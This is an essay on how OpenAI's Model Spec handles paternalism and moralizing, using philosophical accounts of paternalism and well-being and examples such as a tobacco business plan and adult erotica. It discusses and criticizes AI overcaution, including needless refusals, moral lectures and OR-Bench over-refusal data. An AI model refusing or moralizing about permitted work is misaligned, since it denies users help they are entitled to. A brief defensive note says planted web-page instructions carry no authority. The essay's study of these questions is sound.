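# Anti-Paternalism and "Treating Adults Like Adults" in OpenAI's Behavior Policies

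## The Model Spec, paternalism and theories of well-being

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how it intends its AI models to behave. Among many other topics, it covers what a model should do when users ask for something that may be bad for them. OpenAI mostly defers to the user, with exceptions, some of them strict. It tells its models to respect people's choices, assume good intentions and avoid moralizing, and in 2025 it added the principle of treating adult users like adults.

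Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with another person's choice for that person's own good. They disagree about when paternalism is justified and about what is good for a person. Both disputes bear on OpenAI's rules, because a rule that goes against a user's wishes for the user's own sake needs some account of how the user would benefit.

### Purpose, authorship and versions

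The October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec lists three aims: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). The first two aims can conflict, because what a user wants may not be good for that user.

OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) says that any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from research, safety, legal and other departments approves the final wording. Outsiders influence it through feedback forms and published criticism. The essay also explains why OpenAI does not simply tell its models to do good. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want the models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions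 to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The Spec describes a target, which OpenAI tries to set zero to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach a model something contrary to it. Training also cannot cover every situation users will bring, and a model that learns the right answers for the wrong reasons can behave wrongly in new situations. The gap remained in October 2026, when the German site KIberblick quoted OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026)). The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT will do.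 It also covers only the model's own behavior, while usage policies, monitoring and the memory feature shape what users experience too.

OpenAI introduced the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024, divided it into objectives, rules and defaults, and gave the public two weeks to comment. It released a revision in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model does not cause significant harm to the user or to others. A version dated October 27, 2025 followed, and in December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. A smaller update on August 18, 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), also partly concerned teenagers. The current text dates from October 29, 2026.

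### The chain of command

A model receives instructions from OpenAI, from developers (the customers who build applications on OpenAI's models), and from users. OpenAI gives its instructions in the Spec or in messages that it inserts into a conversation. When instructions conflict, the chain of command, which is OpenAI's ranking of these sources, determines which one prevails. Every rule in the Spec and every message has an authority level, and the 2025 text has five such levels.

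Root rules have the highest authority in the Model Spec. They come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation, not even OpenAI through messages it inserts. Most of them are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or to direct physical harm, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb. OpenAI says it imposes root rules only where it thinks the whole range of developers and users needs them, because it expects AI to become as basic to society as internet infrastructure. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

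System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them by product or by user group, such as age. Developers and users cannot change them, so if a system message applies stricter rules to a fifteen-year-old's account, the fifteen-year-old cannot lift them by asking.

Developers' instructions come next, ahead of users'. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant and tells the model to discuss only banking, a customer who asks for a love poem will not get one. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. The Spec therefore allows a developer to run a far more protective product than ChatGPT.

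Users' messages rank fourth, together with the rules in the Spec that users may explicitly change, including those on truthfulness and objectivity. A user can get a one-sided case for a policy by asking for one. But OpenAI says these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so the model should not become partisan because it has guessed the user's politics.

Guidelines, which mostly concern tone and style, are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and context alone can override them. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Material such as web pages, quoted text and the output of software tools has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it, so a hidden instruction in a web page to forward someone's email carries no weight by itself.

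The 2025 text mentions paternalism in its description of guidelines. OpenAI wrote that it prefers to put "as many instructions as possible" at this lowest level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". It promised to prefer rules that users can easily set aside, but did not promise that no rule would ever protect users from themselves. Two requests from the March 2026 essay show this most clearly. The request for a bomb falls under a rule that no user can change. When a user asks the model to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun, only a low-ranking default against abuse applies, so the model should generally go along.

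Respecting a user's authority also means more than obeying their literal words. If a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file, it has followed a possible reading of the request but not the user's intent. The 2025 Model Spec lists this example among its risks. The remedy is to consider the user's goals and ask a question when the answer matters.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared the current text with its predecessor and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Root instructions still come only from the Spec, users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines still give way to context. The duty to control side effects has moved from root level to user level, and two former user-level sections, on loving humanity and on being curious, are no longer separate sections.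 Mowshowitz regretted their removal as separate sections and thought OpenAI had mistaken them for matters of style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

The new version deals more with memory and past conversations, so it needed a rule for what a model only infers about someone. KIberblick reports that inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a model has inferred from old chats that a user likes long answers, but the user now asks for a short one, the answer should be short.

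The October 2026 text also warns against paternalism, in a passage on how to read people's intentions. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in the wording that Mowshowitz quotes, replaces the person's judgment with its own and so risks "paternalism or worse". The same passage criticizes models that follow instructions only literally or chase immediate approval. OpenAI's concern in 2025 was rules that users could not change, whereas here it is a model that makes changes on its own, on the assumption that it knows users better than they know themselves. Very flexible defaults do not prevent this and may make it more likely, since a model that adapts to unspoken cues has to guess what they mean.

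### The five values of October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the current version and explains that OpenAI reorganized the document around values because models increasingly face situations their instructions do not address and need to understand human intentions to exercise good judgment there. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what each value means.

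- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency means leaving people better able to grasp their situation, make their own decisions and carry them out.
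- Care means taking into account how things stand for the people affected, keeping to the social and professional norms that apply, and producing dependable work.

Few people would object to any of these values, but Mowshowitz notes that they often conflict and that the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs between them. A list of values cannot settle a trade-off without a ranking. When a user wants something that may hurt them, faithfulness and harm minimization seem to conflict. How much they conflict depends on what counts as harm and what counts as the user's intent. Philosophers have long worked on both questions.

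### Paternalism and moralism

Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, gives the standard definition of paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. One person, X, acts paternalistically toward another, Y, by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that this will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

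A smoker wants a cigarette after dinner at a friend's house. She also wants to quit, and the friend knows it. If he hides her packet while she is out of the room to help her quit, all three conditions hold and he has acted paternalistically. If he hides it because smoke brings on his own asthma, he is protecting himself, and the third condition fails. If she gave him the packet that morning and told him to keep it from her whatever she said later, she has arguably consented. But she may now be demanding it back, and philosophers disagree about which of her two instructions he should follow. If he only reminds her that she meant to stop, he has hardly interfered.

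A chatbot can refuse, withhold information, mislead, or add a warning, and these differ a good deal in how far they meet Dworkin's first condition, interference with a person's liberty or autonomy. Lying to someone for their own good clearly interferes with their autonomy, while adding a warning to a full answer leaves them with the same options. Refusals are harder to classify, because the user can usually go elsewhere, and declining to help someone is normally a weaker interference than stopping them. But Dworkin's definition covers omissions, and a refusal matters more when the user has good reason to expect help or nowhere else to get it. The reason for the refusal matters too. Refusing to help with a bomb protects other people, so it is not paternalistic. Refusing to roast an adult who asked for a roast, because the jokes might sting, comes much closer to paternalism. A rule that lets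 or requires a model to go against a user's stated wish for that user's own good can be called a welfare exception.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is uninformed, impaired or otherwise not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. The usual example is John Stuart Mill's, in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man learns of the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist may still hold him back. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, and he doubted that it should be called paternalism, since it protects people from choices that are not really theirs.

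This division is hard to apply to the smoker. She is a sober adult who has read the warning on every packet for two decades, so a soft paternalist seems to have no grounds for interfering. But nicotine is addictive, and one can argue that a craving she wishes she did not have makes her choice less than fully voluntary. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and required more of it for harms that were more serious and less reversible. One cigarette does little damage and she can refuse the next one, so by this standard a modest degree of voluntariness is enough, while a choice that could kill her tonight would require much more.

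Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, a distinction independent of Feinberg's. A weak paternalist interferes with someone's means when they defeat that person's own ends, while a strong paternalist overrides ends he considers mistaken. The friend who hides the packet because she wants to quit is a weak paternalist. If she didn't want to quit, and he hid it because he thinks she should care more about her health, he would be a strong one. In both cases he goes against what she wants at that moment.

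A moralist, unlike a paternalist, discourages conduct because it is wrong, whether or not it harms the person who chooses it. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg discussed whether the state may forbid conduct simply because it is immoral. In private life, moralism more often takes the form of a lecture. The friend moralizes without stopping her from doing anything if he hands over the packet with remarks about weakness of character, whereas hiding it without reproach is paternalism with no moral judgment. A company could therefore train its models to stop being paternalistic and find that they still moralize, or the reverse.

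### Three theories of well-being

Whether a smoker would be better off without a cigarette depends partly on facts about tobacco and partly on what well-being is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the main theories of well-being into three families in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and later writers have largely kept his division.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. They would judge the cigarette by its effects on the smoker's experience over her whole life. It brings a few minutes of enjoyment, part of which is only relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes produced. It also slightly raises her risk of painful disease and makes quitting take longer. A single cigarette may be good for her on balance even if the habit is very bad for her. Her wants matter only as evidence of what she will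 enjoy, and she may be wrong about that. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than their experiences.

Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are fulfilled. This avoids Nozick's objection because people can want things outside their own experience. The simplest form of the theory uses people's actual preferences, but the smoker's conflict. At nine in the evening she wants a cigarette more than she wants to quit, though her wish to quit is steadier over the year, so the theory needs some way to weigh the two.

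Parfit thought the desire theory of well-being did better if it counted only global preferences, which concern how a large part of one's life, or the whole of it, should go. He used an example to show why adding up all fulfilled desires fails. Suppose someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for it, which you can satisfy at once because you will always have a free supply. Adding up fulfilled desires implies that the drug improves your life, since it gives you thousands of strong desires that are all fulfilled, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. The smoker's wish to be a person who no longer smokes is a global preference, unlike her desire for this cigarette. But whether quitting is better for her depends on her own preferences. Another smoker might consider the same risks and prefer, for life as a whole, to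 keep smoking, and the global version implies that this smoker is better off continuing.

Other preference theorists ask what a person would want if well informed and thinking clearly. This version handles mistakes easily. If the smoker believed that filters made cigarettes harmless, her desire would lose much of its weight. But she doesn't believe that. She differs from her clearer-headed self mainly in her craving, and it is far from obvious that she must be free of it to judge a pleasure it contributes to. In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more careful test, based on what a fully informed version of her would want her to want, given who she is, addiction included. That adviser might recommend nicotine patches and a slow reduction, whereas a cruder test would favor a plan that requires willpower she doesn't have.

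No one can ask a person's informed self what she thinks, so any version of the informed test relies on someone's guess. A guesser who already disapproves of smoking will probably conclude that the informed self disapproves too. Taking the person's actual preferences at face value avoids this danger, but it counts her confusions and passing urges as part of her good.

A person with perfect information may still want something that looks worthless. John Rawls imagined a man of great ability whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If he still wants to do this knowing all the facts, a preference theorist has to say that a life of counting grass is good for him. Objective-list theorists deny this and hold that some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's sample list included knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities. Others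 add friendship or health.

On an objective list theory, health and the achievement of beating an addiction both count in favor of the smoker quitting, even if she cares little about either when she wants a cigarette after dinner. But enjoyment also appears on many lists, and if she smokes on the balcony with old friends, the friendship counts too. Such theories usually lack a way to say how much companionship makes up for how much risk, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. Railton also pressed the objection that it is strange to call something *her* good if it could never engage her at all.

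None of these theories settles whether the friend may hide the smoker's cigarettes. Mill was a hedonist of a kind, but he argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling them. An objective-list theorist can reach a similar conclusion by putting autonomy on the list and giving it great weight. An informed-preference theorist could support a good deal of interference if confident enough that the smoker would be grateful if she saw her situation more clearly. People who defer to her may do so because they think she is the best judge of her own good, or because they think the decision is hers even if she judges badly. Both reasons support leaving her alone when she probably knows best, but only the second does when she is plainly mistaken.

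## A tobacco business plan: help without moral judgment

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then sets out a structured plan. The rejected answer opens with ethical concerns and a list of ethical questions. OpenAI objects that this makes the user justify going into the business at all. OpenAI reprinted the example in its March 2026 essay to illustrate intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental.

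### Why the model should write the plan

The example appears in a section called "Assume best intentions", which has root authority in the 2025 text. There OpenAI tells its models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. Disapproval is therefore not a reason to refuse, and a model may decline only if a rule or an instruction forbids the task. Most of those rules are in another section, "Stay in bounds". When OpenAI released the February 2025 revision, it said it meant "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason for its models to refuse.

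A model can check the tobacco request against that section. A business plan contains no weapon recipe, private data or sexual content involving minors. The rule against facilitating illicit behavior does not apply, because selling cigarettes to adults is lawful in nearly every country. Nothing on the list applies, so the model should help.

That explains why a refusal would be wrong, but the rejected answer is not quite a refusal, since it might still give the plan after discussing the ethics. Two other rules count against discussing the ethics first. "No other objectives", also a root section, bars a model from making the enforcement of law or morality its own goal. "Don't have an agenda" bars it from steering the user toward its own ends through pressure, selective emphasis or declining to engage.

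The model may still mention health. OpenAI's heading for the example is about giving helpful context without a subjective moral judgment. A competent plan for a cigarette maker has to cover health warnings, advertising bans, excise taxes and lawsuits, which exist largely because smoking kills people. The founder will read about the harm as costs and legal constraints, as a consultant would present it.

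The rules also cover only unsolicited moral judgment. A user who asks for the best moral case against the tobacco industry should get it. A public-health charity that builds an assistant could instruct it not to help with any tobacco work.

### Reading ambiguous requests

The founder's request is clear, so the model hardly needs to assume anything about intentions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user types only "legal insider trading". This could be a clumsy attempt to learn how to get away with a crime, or it could equally be a question about the lawful kind, in which executives trade shares in their own company under the regulator's rules. When some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable and others are not, OpenAI tells the model to choose an acceptable one and not judge the person. The approved answer explains the lawful practice, while the rejected one refuses and calls insider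 trading illegal and unethical. The refusal is rude to a user who has probably done nothing wrong, and it is also mistaken, because the user specified the legal version.

OpenAI forbids the model from asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the model should give the formula, work out the answer and add a short safety note. It should not ask whether the person plans to build the bomb. OpenAI does not give a reason here, but a plausible one is that such a question catches only dangerous people who answer honestly and treats everyone else as a suspect.

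The answer changes when the user volunteers a bad purpose. If a user says they want to build a bomb and asks for a volume calculation to work out how much explosive to buy, the model should refuse, even though the arithmetic is in any school textbook. OpenAI explains that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit behavior. This is surprising alongside the tobacco example, because by the same reasoning one might think that writing a business plan for a cigarette company endorses cigarettes. OpenAI distinguishes the two cases by legality (and, for bombs, the obvious danger), and does not argue that assistance is morally neutral in general.

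OpenAI accepts that reading requests charitably can help people who lie about their purpose. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list without detailed instructions, but a thief could get the same list by pretending to be a shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this human misuse rather than misbehavior by the AI, and handles it through its usage policies, which allow the company to act against the user's account.

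### Refusing without a lecture

Even when a model must refuse a request, OpenAI does not want it to judge, condescend to or shame the user for asking. The model can state neutrally that something is illegal and what the consequences may be, or suggest an alternative. For example, if a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline in a sentence and then offer help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate. A bare refusal counts as a violation because wanting the claim paid is a legitimate goal.

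The restriction on lecturing also applies to much worse requests. If a user seems open to joining a violent extremist group, OpenAI wants the model to discourage it without moralizing or lecturing. The approved reply to someone considering ISIS describes the group's violence and the legal risks, and suggests talking to someone they trust. The restriction therefore limits only how the model tries to keep the person out of ISIS, and does not require it to be neutral about everything.

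### Dogs from breeders, and moral reasons that belong in an answer

Sometimes the user's question itself raises a moral issue. OpenAI's example is a user who asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer says that adoption can save a life and reduce overpopulation, but that a shelter dog's history may be uncertain. It then lists the advantages of a reputable breeder, such as known traits and health records. The rejected answer says that adoption is often considered the better choice, citing euthanasia, overpopulation and puppy mills. OpenAI finds its tone too moralistic and worries that it would alienate people with valid reasons to use a breeder.

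Both answers contain moral considerations, and the facts in the rejected one may well be true, but the rejected answer is faulty because it delivers a verdict and leaves out the case for the other side. In the tobacco example, the user has asked for a business plan and has not invited a comparison of careers, so even a balanced discussion of the ethics would be out of place at the start. As a rough rule for both examples, moral considerations may appear when they help answer the question, and the user draws the conclusion.

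The dog example comes under "Assume an objective point of view", a user-level default. A user can override it by saying "just tell me which one you'd pick". OpenAI also limits the default itself. On euthanasia, a model should lay out laws, norms and differing views without taking a side. But if asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide can be justified, it should say plainly that these things are wrong.

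### From the 2024 defaults to the current text

These ideas were already in the first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists that version's default behaviors, which include assuming best intentions, being as helpful as possible without overstepping, taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind.

By October 2025 OpenAI had moved the assumption of best intentions from the defaults to root level. The change is limited because the section still describes its assumptions about users as defaults, which instructions from higher in the chain of command can override. OpenAI had also loosened the rule about changing minds, which now bans only persuasion that the model undertakes for its own purposes. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks to be talked out of it, the model should give arguments for taxes. Replying that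 everyone is entitled to an opinion counts as a violation.

The version of October 29, 2026 keeps the same general approach to contested questions. Constantin reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. For a tobacco business plan, the norms of the relevant profession discourage moral judgment, since business consultants do not usually begin by asking clients to defend their industry. Broader social norms could in principle still lead the model to moralize, because many people disapprove of the tobacco trade.

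Under another new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider what a user would want if they learned relevant facts, noticed effects they had missed or took more time over the decision. The model may raise such things when appropriate and should then leave the decision to the user. This gives it little license to moralize to the tobacco founder, who already knows that cigarettes cause cancer. If the founder planned sweet flavors without knowing that they appeal to teenagers, the model could mention this in a sentence, because it would be new to the founder and would also matter to regulators.

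### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI first defends the approach on grounds of intellectual freedom, which it defines as the freedom to have, hear and discuss ideas. It considers this freedom a foundation of a self-governing society. It also worries that a model giving the same evasive answer to hundreds of millions of people could push a viewpoint out of public life, whereas one librarian who avoids a subject has little effect on public debate.

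This is a good argument for answering questions about taxes or Tiananmen Square, but it is less convincing for the example OpenAI gave, a tobacco business plan. Such plans express few ideas, so a society whose chatbots declined to write them would still have a wide range of viewpoints. The founder wants practical help with a lawful project, so the freedom at stake is closer to the freedom to choose an occupation than to freedom of thought.

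OpenAI's other argument, that it should not adjudicate morality for everyone, fits better. The same March 2026 essay adds that greater intelligence will not settle which moral trade-offs a model should make. A capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, because there are objective tests of success, but many ethical questions have no answer that everyone accepts. Also, if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide everything case by case, and people outside the company would have nothing specific to argue with.

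Critics could reply that OpenAI makes moral judgments anyway. Under the 2025 text, if a user asks for a roommate ad saying "no white people," the assistant should write the ad without the exclusion, but if the user asks for one saying "no parents," it should include it. Some people would consider both exclusions unfair, and others would consider both a private matter. OpenAI distinguishes between them based on its list of protected groups and applies that distinction to everyone.

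A more modest version of the argument still holds despite this reply. Any company that trains a model makes moral choices, but OpenAI can try to make few of them, publish them, and keep the model from adding more during a conversation. A critic who dislikes the roommate rule can point to its text and ask for a change, which nobody could do with disapproval that a model produced on its own about one user's business.

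### Moralism more than paternalism

The ethical questions in the rejected tobacco answer are hard to call paternalistic because they don't serve the founder's own good. A successful cigarette company might make the founder rich, but the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, and almost all of them are customers or people who breathe customers' smoke. A warning that most new consumer brands fail, or that litigation could ruin the company, would at least concern the founder's welfare. The rejected answer is moralistic because it questions whether the founder is acting ethically.

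Most of the people harmed by tobacco, however, choose to smoke. "Paternalism", a 1972 essay by Gerald Dworkin, discusses nearly the same case, a state ban on manufacturing cigarettes. The state might claim that the ban prevents harm to others, as it does when it stops a factory from polluting the air. Dworkin distinguished the two cases because smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, whereas people living near the factory cannot avoid the fumes. He called restrictions like the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism, because they limit one group's freedom to protect another group from its own choices.

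If a model refused to write the plan in order to protect future smokers, it would be practicing what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, toward people who are not in the conversation. If it refused for the sake of children in smokers' homes, it would be trying to prevent ordinary harm to others, which even a strict anti-paternalist like Mill accepted as a reason for interference. Respect for the founder's autonomy therefore can't fully justify helping. OpenAI also has to argue that lawmakers, not a chatbot, should decide which businesses are too harmful to exist.

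Relying on the law in this way makes the answer depend on where the user lives. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004 and lifted the ban only in the early 2020s. During the ban, a model following the 2025 rules should have declined to help with a plan to sell cigarettes there, because the plan would have been illegal. It should have helped with the same plan in a neighboring country where selling cigarettes was legal, even though they would have been just as harmful.

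### Is silence a stance?

Critics of neutrality often say that staying silent amounts to taking a side. A model that writes the tobacco plan without comment treats the business as normal, and doing so for everyone who asks may help make the business seem normal. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a guideline called "No topic is off limits", which says that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. By that reasoning, leaving the ethics out of a tobacco plan can presumably endorse the industry, just as refusing to talk about Tiananmen Square can endorse the official account. The same document lists selective omission as a way of steering a user, and describes withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a form of lying.

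OpenAI replies that an AI assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that the principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong or offensive. This reply does not on its own answer the critics, who deny that an AI can assist people without shaping them.

OpenAI's own rule on omissions provides a better answer. Under that rule, an omission matters if it misleads the user. Someone who asks about Tiananmen Square and hears only about its architecture gets a false picture. But leaving a moral preface out of a tobacco business plan doesn't mislead the user, because the dangers of smoking are printed on the product.

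In the next message, the founder can also ask about the ethics of selling tobacco and get a full reply, whereas a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square prevents any discussion of it.

This answer works less well for harms that users do not know about. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 text have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older tobacco example is open to a similar complaint, because the product is legal and its dangers are well known. A harder case is a founder who wants a plan for a lawful lending app and copies a fee structure without realizing that it traps poor borrowers in debt. Explaining how the fees work would give the founder missing information, and calling the business predatory would pass judgment, but a single sentence can easily do both.

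### Safe completions and the evidence on refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a change in OpenAI's training that bears on these rules. Earlier training taught models to sort requests by apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This worked badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as biology questions where a general answer is safe and a detailed protocol is not. Under the new method, trainers penalize answers that break safety policy, more heavily for worse violations, and reward the remaining answers for helpfulness. A model can earn that reward by doing the task, or by declining part of it and offering something safe and useful.

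The team compared models trained in the two ways in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which used the new method, with an earlier production model. They found that the new training made answers safer, especially on dual-use questions, made the remaining failures less severe and increased helpfulness. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. The method suits the rule against interrogating users, because a model that considers what its answer would enable has less need to guess at motives. It makes little difference for the tobacco founder, because the business plan contains nothing to withhold.

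Alongside its March 2026 essay, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with few examples. OpenAI compared successive models' compliance with each section and concluded that the improvement in alignment was broad and real, though it acknowledged that a small part of the gain came from judging older models by newer rules. With so few examples per rule, the test can reveal that a model has misunderstood the rule against moralizing, but it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT moralizes in ordinary use.

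Outside OpenAI, Cui, Chiang, Stoica and colleagues (2025) measured needless refusals on a larger scale in *OR-Bench*. They generated 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not, along with 600 toxic ones, and tested 32 models. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. A developer trying to reduce needless refusals may therefore have to work to keep the model from accepting more of the dangerous requests too. Safe completions are meant to solve this problem.

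Two 2025 studies provide some evidence on how people react to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu, Zhao and colleagues had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Participants' reactions depended heavily on the style of the response and hardly at all on the motive behind the query. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Stefan Pasch analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than either ordinary answers or refusals on technical grounds. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and fitted the context.

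Pasch's result is the most relevant to the tobacco case because it suggests that people mind a moral objection more than a plain "I can't". But it comes from votes on users' own requests, so the requests that drew ethical refusals may have differed in other ways from those that drew technical ones. Both studies also concern refusals, whereas the assistant in OpenAI's example may moralize and still give the founder a business plan. To measure the effect of moralizing alone, researchers would have to show people the same complete plan with and without the ethical questions at the top.

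## Erotica for verified adults and the 2025 principle on adult users

An adult who wants explicit erotica, like the tobacco founder, is asking for something lawful in most countries, and reading a sex scene is far less dangerous than smoking. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI still told its models to decline such requests. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, as part of a principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI has since restated the principle but has not released the feature.

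### Origin and wording of the principle

In a post on X on August 10, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI planned to treat adult users like adults, and that this would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He explained the idea more fully in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), which OpenAI published on September 16. He said three principles were in conflict: users' privacy, users' freedom and the safety of teenagers.

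Altman wrote that people inside OpenAI used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" to talk about the principle of freedom, which he explained as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". He wanted people to be able to use OpenAI's tools as they like "within very broad bounds of safety". By default a model will not flirt much, he wrote, but it should flirt if an adult asks. He also wrote that it should help an adult who asks for help with fiction that depicts a suicide.

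He did not say whose harm counts. If he meant only harm to other people, the principle is close to Mill's, and an adult's own good is never a reason to refuse a request. If he also meant harm to the adult who asks, OpenAI could follow the principle and still be thoroughly paternalistic.

On October 14 Altman posted on X again, and the technology news site 404 Media quoted the post in *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the restrictions. In December, as it introduced age checks more fully, it would allow more, including "erotica for verified adults".

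The remark about erotica drew far more attention than the rest of the post, and Altman clarified it the next day. He wrote that erotica was just one example of more freedom for adults. He said OpenAI was not loosening any policy on mental health, would still forbid things that harm others, and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. He also wrote that "without being paternalistic we will attempt to help users achieve their long-term goals." He added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to the age limits on R-rated films.

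The clarification makes the September essay more definite. OpenAI would forbid harm to others and would protect users from themselves mainly when they were in crisis. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, since a crisis can make a choice less voluntary. The promise about long-term goals is harder to reconcile with that position. A company that helps people toward their long-term goals needs some idea of what those goals are, and in August Altman had been ready to push back on users for the sake of what they really wanted. The October 2026 Spec warns models against privately deciding what users really want.

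### The Spec's rule on erotica

Twelve days after the clarification, OpenAI released a version of the Model Spec that still barred its models from generating erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, or extreme gore, whether in text, sound or images. It made an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved answer, the assistant says it can't write sexually explicit content, then tells a story in which tension builds between the two characters without anything graphic. An explicit version is a violation. But if a user asks what happens during intercourse, the model should explain the biology, and refusing the question as erotic is also a violation.

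The artistic exception is hard to reconcile with the train story, because a short story is a work of art by most definitions. OpenAI presumably means the exception for works in which sex serves some other purpose, but a novelist would struggle to predict which scenes qualify.

Another rule allows some explicit text by telling models to translate, summarize or correct material that users supply, even if the models would not be allowed to write it from scratch. If a novelist pastes in an explicit chapter and asks for better grammar, the model should fix the grammar without adding anything explicit. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the text can do little more harm with a corrected copy. This exception suggests that the company is not trying to protect adults from reading erotica.

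The ban had system-level authority, so OpenAI could lift it for adults alone by telling the model in a message that a particular user was an adult. This made the system level a natural place for a ban that OpenAI hoped to relax later.

In a note beside the rule, OpenAI said that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Spec appeared in May 2024. It was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, while still strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, which harm the people they depict.

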